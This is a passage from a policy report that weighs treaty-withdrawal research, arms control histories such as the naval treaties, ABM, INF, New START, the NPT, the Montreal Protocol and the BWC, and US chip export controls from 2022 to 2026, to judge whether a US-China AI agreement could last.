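*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in that period, 191 (3.5%) had lost at least one member. Among the oldest, those from the late 1940s, the figure was 14%.

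These numbers are a poor guide to a treaty between the United States and China. Helfer left out two-party treaties, partly because one side's withdrawal ends them, and notes that exits from them are much more numerous. The data also could not show whether a few states accounted for most exits, so they do not show whether powerful states leave more readily than others. A count of formal withdrawals also omits cases where governments stopped enforcing a treaty's rules without leaving it.

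A state that leaves an agreement may still want to cooperate. The United States quit the International Labor Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s to press them to change, and later rejoined both. Iceland left the international whaling convention in 1992, helped found a rival body with other whaling states, and rejoined the convention ten years later. A state that leads in AI might likewise withdraw, or threaten to, in order to get better terms.

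*Hello, Goodbye* (2019), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, examines what predicts withdrawal from international organizations, using data on 493 organizations since 1945 and about 200 withdrawals. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of the other members, and when other states had already left. Nationalism did not explain the pattern. These are correlations across many kinds of organizations, and preferences can diverge for many reasons besides a shift in power. Still, they suggest watching what governments want from an AI agreement as well as how capable their AI is.

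*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which uses data up to 2014 and 2015, finds that a single exit seldom means an organization is about to collapse, although several exits can end it. An AI agreement with many members might survive the loss of a minor one. If the member leading in AI left, the others would have to decide whether to keep restraining themselves while it raced ahead.

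### Political upheaval and arms control

The studies so far include few agreements between military rivals. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) assembled a dataset of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and used it to study when adversaries sign them and how much monitoring they accept. The main finding is that agreements become more likely when a rival's domestic politics are volatile, for example after a change of leader or during mass unrest.

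The link between volatility and formal agreements is surprising, because uncertainty usually makes cooperation harder. Vaynman argues that states with stable expectations have little reason to sign anything. A state that is confident of its rival's restraint can rely on an informal understanding, and one that expects to be cheated sees no point in signing. Volatility makes both less certain. The trusting state then hedges by asking for a formal agreement with light monitoring, while the suspicious state becomes willing to risk an agreement if monitoring is intensive.

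Gan's payoffs (2.5 if both comply, 0.6 if only the rival advances, 1.0 for a race) can illustrate the second case. If a government thinks its rival has a 10% chance of complying, signing is worth 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.79, less than the 1.0 from racing, so it races. If a new leader in the rival state raises that chance to 40%, signing is worth 1.36 before the cost of monitoring, so the government has a reason to sign even though it still thinks its rival will probably cheat.

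Domestic volatility takes many forms, so a dataset has to group quite different events together. Rivals may also sign during upheavals for another reason, such as a shortage of money that causes both the unrest and the wish to spend less on weapons. More importantly, Vaynman's result concerns how agreements begin, and a higher rate of signing doesn't show how long the signatories will comply. A change of government that makes an AI agreement possible could be followed by another that ends it.

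### Applying the record to AI

Helfer's 3.5% far understates the chance that an AI treaty would lose a member. Security agreements are a small part of the treaty record, and many of them differ greatly from a bargain between near equals. Vaynman's 225 agreements span three centuries and include terms that winners imposed on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles.

The balance in AI can also shift faster than these studies measure. Von Stein's data have one observation per country per year, and Simmons and Hopkins compare countries over six-year windows. SCSP estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models tripled during 2025, which yearly data would show as a single step. None of these studies tests how a treaty fares when the balance between its main parties changes that quickly, and there are almost no historical cases to test.

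The selection problem, however, applies directly to AI agreements, because the first ones will probably be easy for their signatories to keep. If a company promises to run safety tests that it was already running, observers can't infer from its perfect compliance how it would treat a rule that delayed a major release by six months.

Unlike the tariff in the earlier example, a fixed limit on AI training restricts developers more as time passes. Suppose that the largest training runs would double in size every six months without a treaty, and that negotiators set a cap at four times today's largest run. For the first year, the cap restricts nobody. After two years, it holds developers to a quarter of what they would otherwise use, and after three years to a sixteenth. The temptation to cheat would grow with that difference, so penalties that were ample at the signing could be far too weak by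 the third year, even if the capability gap had not changed.

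## Arms control agreements that collapsed and agreements that held

Most of the treaties in those datasets never limited what the strongest states could build. The main exceptions are arms control agreements, which are few enough to examine one at a time. Four of the best known have ended: the naval treaties between the world wars, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and New START. Agreements that survived need examining too, because they might share whatever those four have in common. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer have lasted through large shifts in power. The Biological Weapons Convention is also still in force, although the Soviet Union violated it for almost two decades.

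### The naval treaties and Japan's exit

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 6, 1922 stopped a battleship race among the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships, the largest class of warship (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands.

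The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Members promised to tell each other when they began building a ship and how large it would be. Spies could count the ships, but tonnage was harder to judge from outside, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited Japan to 60% of American tonnage. Japanese naval strategists doubted that was enough to win a battle in the Pacific, and many wanted 70%. Japan accepted 60% in return for limits on Pacific bases, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute. American code-breakers had been reading Japan's cables, so the American delegation knew what Tokyo would settle for. A negotiator who knows this can keep most of the gains from a deal, but if the other side gains little, even a small change in circumstances can make it want to leave.

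For about five years, governments scrapped ships on schedule and cut naval budgets. Competition then moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser limits in 1927, but another in London succeeded in 1930. The London treaty also barred its members from starting replacement battleships from 1931 through 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Japan got almost 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall. Japan's ratio in heavy cruisers would peak at 72.2% in 1935, then fall toward 60% as the United States completed its own.

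The London treaty caused a bitter fight in Tokyo. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that Japan could not win the arms race that might follow if it refused, and he needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of his wounds. Admiral Kanji Katō, who had led the opposition, forced the treaty's supporters out of influential navy positions. Japan then invaded Manchuria, left the League of Nations and demanded the same naval limit as Britain and the United States.

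Japan left the Washington naval treaty legally. The treaty was to run until December 31, 1936, and would end then for every member if any one of them gave two years' notice. *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (Hull, 1934) confirmed that Japan's notice had arrived on December 29, 1934 and that the limits would remain in force until the end of 1936. Japan's ambassador said in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to abolish the treaty's naval ratios. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. In a telegram, the US State Department accepted that Japan had a legal right to leave, and contrasted this with Japan's illegal breach of a separate treaty on China.

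When Japan gave notice in 1934, Time reported that the Washington and London naval treaties would both lapse on the last day of 1936. Some accounts date the end of the naval limits too early, either to that notice or to January 15, 1936, when Japan's delegates walked out of another London conference.

A shift in power only partly explains this exit. The balance was moving against Japan, because its cruiser ratio was about to fall and Congress had approved more than a hundred new American ships in 1934. Japan therefore had a reason to act early, like the declining party in Powell's model. But leaving the treaty exposed Japan to a race against a much richer country, with no limit on what that country could build. The naval staff hoped to make up for smaller numbers with larger ships. In October 1934, before Japan gave notice, the staff had asked for designs of a battleship with 18-inch guns,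 which the treaty banned.

Domestic politics explains more of the treaty's collapse. Katō's faction ignored diplomats and generals who warned against provoking an arms race. In the 1920s, political leaders had thought that cutting arms spending would promote prosperity, but by the mid-1930s building warships seemed to revive the economy, so all three main naval powers lost one of the benefits of complying. The Los Angeles Times greeted the walkout with "So now for a naval race!" American and British leaders made little effort to save the treaty because they were convinced that they would win such a race.

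In 1937, Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship almost twice the old size limit. The United States, Britain and France had signed a looser treaty in 1936, and they raised its battleship limit in 1938 because Japan had not joined.

Historians disagree about whether the naval limits caused or delayed the rivalry that led to war in the Pacific. Stephen Pelz traced the race that ended at Pearl Harbor to the failure of the 1936 conference, which implies that the limits had restrained it. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* calls the settlement "but a truce" in a longer competition. O'Brien (2017), in *The Washington Treaty era, 1919–1936*, notes that later critics blamed the treaties for encouraging dictators and war, but considers them useful, if limited. Delay seems the better reading, because both navies were already planning to fight each other when they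 signed. But the 60% ratio gave Katō's faction a grievance to organize around, and so helped create the opposition that ended the treaty.

### The ABM Treaty and a leader that wanted out

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the ABM Treaty not to build nationwide defenses against long-range missiles. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Without nationwide defenses, neither country would need to keep adding missiles to overcome them, and neither could strike first and hope to block the retaliation.

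The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check each other's compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Satellite monitoring worked well because a nationwide missile defense needs very large radars that take years to build. American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a location the treaty did not allow, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

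The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required little sacrifice at first, because missile defenses barely worked. The United States opened its one permitted site in 1975 and shut it within months. Eric Edelman's 2021 paper for CSBA, an American defense think tank, describes how North Korea's missile test of August 1998, along with concern about Iraq and Iran, persuaded the Clinton administration to seek a limited defense against small arsenals. Clinton tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice on December 13, 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002.

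The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted to build a national missile defense that the treaty prohibited. It did not accuse Russia of a new violation that made the treaty worthless, so this was a participation problem that better verification could not have solved. A weakened Russia could do little to punish the United States for leaving. The case matches the realist prediction that when the gap between the parties widens, the leader asks for looser limits and leaves if it cannot get them. Institutionalists can also point out that the United States tried to amend the treaty first. New technology and domestic politics contributed, since interceptors now had some chance of stopping a few missiles and many Republicans had long wanted a national defense.

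The consequences of the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are the most disputed part of its history. Edelman emphasizes that the withdrawal did not stop cooperation. In May 2002, before it took effect, the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. He attributes the later decline in relations mainly to other events, including the Iraq War and the popular uprisings in Georgia and Ukraine that President Vladimir Putin blamed on the West.

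Critics of the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty see it as the beginning of the end for nuclear arms control. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018, Putin presented new nuclear weapons as Russia's response to American missile defenses. One of them, a maneuvering glider, grew out of a Soviet program of the 1980s. Its origin is evidence that missile defense plans provoke new weapons, but weaker evidence that the 2001 decision to leave the treaty did so.

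The Moscow Treaty shows that American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty didn't immediately end cooperation with Russia, but Edelman's own account contains evidence of a slower effect. When Russia's defense minister complained about the INF Treaty in 2005, U.S. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld joked that Russia would have to leave it first because the United States had already left the ABM Treaty.

### The INF Treaty and a missile race outside it

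The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors visited bases and watched factory gates, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. After that, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered a shrinking share of the world's intermediate-range missiles, because China, Pakistan and others were free to build them. In 2007 Russia's defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Moscow wanted such missiles in its south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China, but the United States would not agree to end the treaty. The two countries asked the rest of the world to join it that year, but no other country did. According to Edelman,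 Russia apparently decided around 2008 to develop missiles within the banned ranges, including the 9M729.

Russia had a participation problem and responded by cheating. If it had withdrawn openly, the United States could have immediately built the same missiles. By violating the treaty secretly, Russia could build missiles while the United States remained bound. In this report's terms, the gain from doing so is the difference between T and R. A party that a rule no longer serves may therefore prefer to stay in the agreement and break the rule.

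In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied the charge and made its own accusations, including that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. After more than five years of diplomacy by two administrations failed to resolve the dispute, the United States gave six months' notice and left the treaty on August 2, 2019. That month, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned.

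Both signatories had come to value the INF Treaty less, so Russia's cheating is only part of the explanation for its collapse. By 2020, according to a Pentagon report that Edelman cites, China had more than 1,250 ground-launched missiles in the range the treaty covered, while the United States had none. Some American officials therefore had a reason to leave even if Russia had complied. How much each motive counted is uncertain, because the violation gave Washington a public case for leaving whatever its main reason was.

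The technology was old by then. China's growth altered the balance, and that country had never made any promise about these missiles.

### New START and its expiry

New START took effect on February 5, 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it carried, so the real totals could be somewhat higher. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged data twice a year. The treaty was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two governments extended it by the full five years in February 2021.

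Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Russia refused to reschedule them and the United States formally accused it of noncompliance in January 2023. The next month, Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty contained a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. Both countries said they would still respect the numerical limits. In the last data they exchanged, from September 2022, Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States had 1,420.

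So verification failed more than three years before the limits expired. The limits continued as two unilateral promises that neither side could fully check.

In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump turned the offer down. But just before the treaty expired, Russia's foreign ministry said Washington had never formally answered. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with nothing to replace it.

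*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked, but those six months produced no agreement. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold talks under the existing conditions. Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the treaty's expiry on American readiness to use what Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) translated as "breakaway nuclear capability", probably meaning stored warheads that the United States could load back onto its missiles. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations would take a long time and were already overdue (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

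The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the statement also had no timetable and that Putin acknowledged nobody would have to comply with it.

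China's growing arsenal is a large part of the difficulty. After the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new agreement that includes China. China has long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, although Xi Jinping did not repeat that condition in Shenzhen. Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. A limit at current levels would fix China in third place, much as the Washington treaty fixed Japan at 60%.

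China's rise cannot explain the whole failure, however. The United States and Russia could have kept their own limits for another year at little risk, since both still had far more warheads than China. Russia had also rejected deeper cuts in 2013 unless China, Britain and France joined the talks, but later called the Trump administration's proposal to include China a "non-starter". The war in Ukraine and the two presidents' choices mattered at least as much. The treaty also had an expiry date, so it would end if either government did nothing, whereas leaving the ABM or INF treaties required a decision.

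### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognizes five states that had already tested nuclear weapons and bars every other member from acquiring them. In return, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check civilian nuclear sites and report suspected violations to the agency's board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council.

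The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and the rise of China. In 1995, its members extended it indefinitely. Countries that became rich enough to build nuclear weapons easily, such as Germany and Japan, still do not have them. South Africa dismantled a small arsenal before joining in 1991.

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are better off complying. Many don't want nuclear weapons, and some rely on American protection instead. When South Korea and Taiwan pursued weapons programs in the 1970s, the United States pressed them to stop, and both had too much to lose by refusing. American power therefore made compliance more valuable to its allies and made the alternative worse.

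North Korea had less to lose by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March 1993, after a dispute over inspections, it gave the required three months' notice, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. It announced its exit again in January 2003 and argued that it owed only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. South Korea and Japan stayed in the treaty, which suggests that one country's exit need not lead threatened neighbors to leave if they have another source of security.

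An opposition group exposed secret nuclear facilities in Iran in 2002, and the IAEA then confirmed that Iran had violated its obligations. Years of sanctions and negotiations led to a separate deal in 2015 that limited Iran's program and allowed extensive inspections. The United States, the strongest party to the deal, left in 2018, wanting a broader one that also covered missiles and Iran's role in regional conflicts. As Wasil and colleagues note, Iran was complying at the time, according to IAEA reports. It reduced its compliance as American sanctions returned, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

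The NPT is thus encouraging evidence that rules can last when powerful states help to impose them on others, but weak evidence that powerful states will restrain themselves. The part of the treaty that binds the five nuclear states is the promise to negotiate disarmament, which they have carried out less than any other part. Kimball writes that they have made no progress on disarmament for more than 15 years and that all are improving their arsenals.

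### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. It first required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. As the science and the substitutes improved, members agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Nearly every country has joined.

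Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop trading in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, after 1990, money from a fund to help them adopt alternatives. China and India joined once rich countries agreed to create the fund.

These measures made staying outside the agreement less attractive and complying more attractive. But the problem was easier than most. US government studies found that reducing CFCs would save the country far more in avoided skin cancers than it cost. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 and stood to profit from selling substitutes. Leading companies rarely have such a good commercial reason to support a rule against their own product.

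Power shifted greatly under the Montreal Protocol, because China became the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1990s. In 2018, scientists reported that global emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, even though countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and emissions soon fell. Because CFCs end up in the atmosphere, scientists could detect the violation without entering factories.

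### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Members who suspect a violation can consult one another or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. The program employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was hidden inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American officials were suspicious but could not prove what had happened. Defectors revealed the scale of the program from 1989 on, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it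 in 1992.

In terms of the earlier formula, the probability of detection was so low that cheating was worthwhile if T was even slightly above C. Some participants later said that Soviet officials believed the United States was cheating, though President Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969, before the convention existed. His decision also helps explain why the treaty survived. The United States had decided that it didn't need biological weapons, partly because it had nuclear ones, so Soviet cheating gave it little reason to resume making them.

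Members later tried to add verification to the convention. The United States rejected the proposed method, and Wasil and colleagues cite its concern about exposing proprietary information, which illustrates the conflict between transparency and security. The convention still has no inspectors. It succeeded in attracting members, but for its first 17 years it failed to restrain the state with the largest program.

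### Four explanations compared

The table compares the pressures on each agreement. The entries are judgments based on the histories above.

| Agreement | Main check | Shift in power | New technology | Cheating | Domestic politics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Notices and spying | Moderate | Moderate | Minor | Decisive in Japan | Ended December 31, 1936 |
| ABM Treaty | Satellites | Large | Moderate | Resolved before exit | Important in the US | US left in 2002 |
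| INF Treaty | Inspectors until 2001 | Large, outside the treaty | Minor | Serious | Moderate | US left in 2019 |
| New START | Inspectors until 2020 | Moderate, outside the treaty | Moderate | Refused inspections | Important on both sides | Expired in 2026 |
| NPT | International inspectors | Large | Moderate | By several members | Minor | In force; North Korea left |
| Montreal Protocol | Reports and air samples | Large | Made compliance cheaper | Limited | Minor | In force and stricter |
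| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Large | Large | Massive | Minor | In force on paper |

Every agreement that lasted also went through a large shift in power, so a shift alone cannot be enough to end a rule. The outcome seems to depend on whether the shift gives an important member a better alternative. American power grew in the 1990s, and the ABM Treaty then prevented the United States from building missile defenses it wanted. China's industrial power grew too, but it would have gained little by making CFCs outside the Montreal Protocol and would have lost trade and money.

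New technology can work in either direction. Better interceptors made the ABM Treaty more burdensome, while better refrigerants made the Montreal Protocol less so.

The INF Treaty is the only one of these agreements where cheating was the main public reason for leaving, and Russia had wanted out for years before the United States accused it of cheating. In the other cases, cheating was minor or the agreement could survive it. Better inspectors could have exposed the Soviet biological program and might have caught the Russian missile earlier, but they would not have kept Japan in the naval treaties or the United States in the ABM Treaty.

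Domestic politics is the hardest explanation to test, because every exit is a government decision and historians can always find people who argued for it. It is most convincing when a government acted against its country's apparent interests, and Japan's exit is the best example. Domestic politics is less necessary to explain the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, since a stronger United States facing new missile threats had a reason to leave whichever party was in power, and Clinton had already sought changes to the treaty.

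Comparing these seven well-known cases helps rule out simple claims, such as that shifts in power always destroy agreements or that good verification is enough to save them. It cannot show how often each cause operates. Several causes changed together in most of the cases, and governments had reasons to misstate their motives.

### What carries over to AI

An AI treaty between the United States and China would also face the problem of a rising outsider, though perhaps later than with missiles, because the two leading states would be inside it from the start. If its limits held for several years while other countries kept advancing, both signatories could end up where Russia said it was in 2007, bound by limits that didn't apply to other countries.

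Limits that lock in a ranking between countries are also likely to cause trouble. If a treaty allowed China 60% of America's compute, its opponents in China could call the ratio an insult, as Katō did. Equal limits would avoid the insult, but the United States would have to give up its advantage in chips, and the British and American governments refused to give up their naval advantage.

Developers would probably compete harder in whatever an AI agreement left unrestricted, as navies did with cruisers after a treaty limited battleships. If the agreement capped training compute, they could develop better algorithms or run existing models for longer. The naval powers took eight years to extend their treaty to cruisers, and an AI agreement would have to be extended sooner.

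The NPT suggests a more durable bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries even while they raced each other. Washington and Beijing might similarly agree to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and smaller states. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, The Korea Times reported. Such a rule would require less of the two leaders but do less to slow the race between them. It would also be harder to enforce than the NPT, because someone can copy an AI model in hours, while producing material for a bomb takes large industrial plants.

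These cases differ from AI most in their pace. Japan's rivals had two years' notice, and its new battleships took about four years to build. The United States argued with Russia over the INF violation for five years before leaving the treaty. The leading American and Chinese models are about six months apart in capability, so the lead could change hands several times during a dispute half as long as the INF one.

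Nuclear rivals also did not have to react to every suspicion of cheating. A 2012 Pentagon report concluded that even a large Russian breakout from New START would have "little to no effect" on America's ability to retaliate, because American submarines would survive an attack. Russia therefore had little to gain from cheating, and the United States could tolerate the loss if Russia did cheat. An AI agreement would lack this protection if a secret lead could become decisive.

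The Montreal Protocol's methods apply only partly to AI regulation. Governments could restrict trade with countries that refuse AI safety rules and pay others to join. But DuPont could replace CFCs with another product and keep its customers, whereas an AI company that stops building more capable models has no obvious substitute to sell.

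## Export controls on advanced chips

A government can hold back a rival's AI without the rival's consent by forbidding its own companies to sell the rival what it needs. The United States has done this with advanced chips since 2022. It sets the terms alone and can loosen them at any time. The controls don't slow American AI, and most of the cost falls on companies that would otherwise sell to China. These should be among the easiest rules for a leading state to keep, so they show how consistently such a state keeps its rules under favorable conditions.

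### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The nearest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom had no founding treaty and no power to punish anyone. Members met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, which they enforced through their own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item asked the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse.

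Western European governments feared the Soviet Union but also wanted to trade with it. At first, American aid helped persuade them to comply, because under the Battle Act of 1951, countries that shipped embargoed goods could lose that aid. The threat weakened as Europe recovered. The members shortened the lists in 1954, after the Korean War, and in 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules for trade with China.

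The United States also gave way to commercial interest. Michael Mastanduno's history of CoCom, *Economic Containment* (1992), describes how the United States became the heaviest user of exceptions during the détente of the 1970s. It became strict again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982, acting outside CoCom, President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honor their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months. In 1987, it emerged that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

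CoCom closed on March 31, 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's exports. For 45 years companies had wanted to sell to the East, and CoCom had survived by shortening its lists of controlled goods and granting exceptions. The big change in the early 1990s was that the Soviet threat disappeared. In Finke's terms, CoCom ended largely because it had served its purpose, though the prospect of new markets made members more willing to agree that it had.

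### Tighter rules, 2022 to January 2025

The American controls on AI chips have changed direction much faster. The last two columns are a simplified judgment of who pushed for and who resisted each change.

| Date | Change | Reason officials gave | Wanted it | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tighter: licenses for the best AI chips and some chipmaking tools sold to China | China's military could use them | Security officials | Chip sellers |
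| October 2023 | Tighter: covers chips redesigned to fit under the first limits | The same | Security officials | Chip sellers |
| December 2024 | Tighter: adds advanced memory and more tools | Slow China's own chipmaking | Security officials | Toolmakers |
| January 2025 | Tighter: licenses almost worldwide (the diffusion rule) | Keep advanced AI from malicious actors | Security officials, Anthropic | Nvidia, the European Commission |
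| April 2025 | Tighter: license for Nvidia's H20 chip | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers | Security officials | Nvidia |
| May 2025 | Looser: no enforcement of the diffusion rule | Innovation and relations with friendly countries | Nvidia, Gulf states | Some security officials |
| July to August 2025 | Looser: H20 sales for a 15% payment | Keep China using American technology | Nvidia, AMD | China hawks in Congress |
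| September 2025 | Tighter: covers affiliates of blacklisted companies | Stop companies avoiding the blacklist | Security officials | China |
| November 2025 | Looser: suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Trade truce with China | China, exporters | China hawks in Congress |
| January 2026 | Looser: case-by-case licenses for the H200 | American leadership in AI | Nvidia, AMD | China hawks in Congress |
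| November 2026 | Tighter: covers overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | Stop those companies training advanced models on American chips | Security officials, Congress | Chip sellers, until that month |

Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies and had to keep as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later, the government began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to China. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, responded with versions for China that had slower connections between chips, which put them just under the limits.

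The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, covered those versions in a revision that took effect on November 17, 2023. The Semiconductor Industry Association had asked the government that July to hold off. Fortune (2023) reported that China and other affected places had provided about a quarter of Nvidia's data center revenue, but the company expected growth elsewhere to more than offset the loss.

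American officials also needed allies, because the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make some of the machines that chip factories depend on. The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of such machines in 2023, under American pressure. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the American export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor.

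The diffusion rule came a week before President Biden left office. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), it required licenses worldwide and covered the weights of closed AI models, the numbers that make up a trained system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, said the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted safety and security conditions. Those aims made it the American chip rule most like a safety regulation.

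Companies never had to comply with most of the diffusion rule. Nvidia called it misguided, and the European Commission objected because the rule capped chip sales to some EU members but not others. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. President Trump was in the Gulf that week, announcing large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

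Dropping the rule this way left exporters unsure what still applied. Since 2023, American exporters had needed a license to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. That requirement stayed in force, as Greenberg Traurig (2026) explains, but a year later the bureau had to publish *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to remind exporters of it.

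### Selling to China again

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, to stay within the 2023 limits. When the government began requiring a license for it in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government relented in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology if they could buy a second-rate American chip.

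In August 2025, the administration announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell such chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies selling sensitive technology. Later that month, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the government had not yet published a regulation setting out the payment.

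In December 2025, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy a much stronger chip, the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on January 15. Officials would now judge each application separately instead of presuming they would refuse it. Sellers had to certify that exports would not delay any American order and that total shipments of a chip to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to American users. An independent American laboratory also had to test each shipment. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

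The bureau gave national security as its reason for a tighter rule in 2023, and later said the looser rule was necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI.

Congress had nearly prevented these sales with a measure called the Gain AI Act. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove it from the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The measure's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting it.

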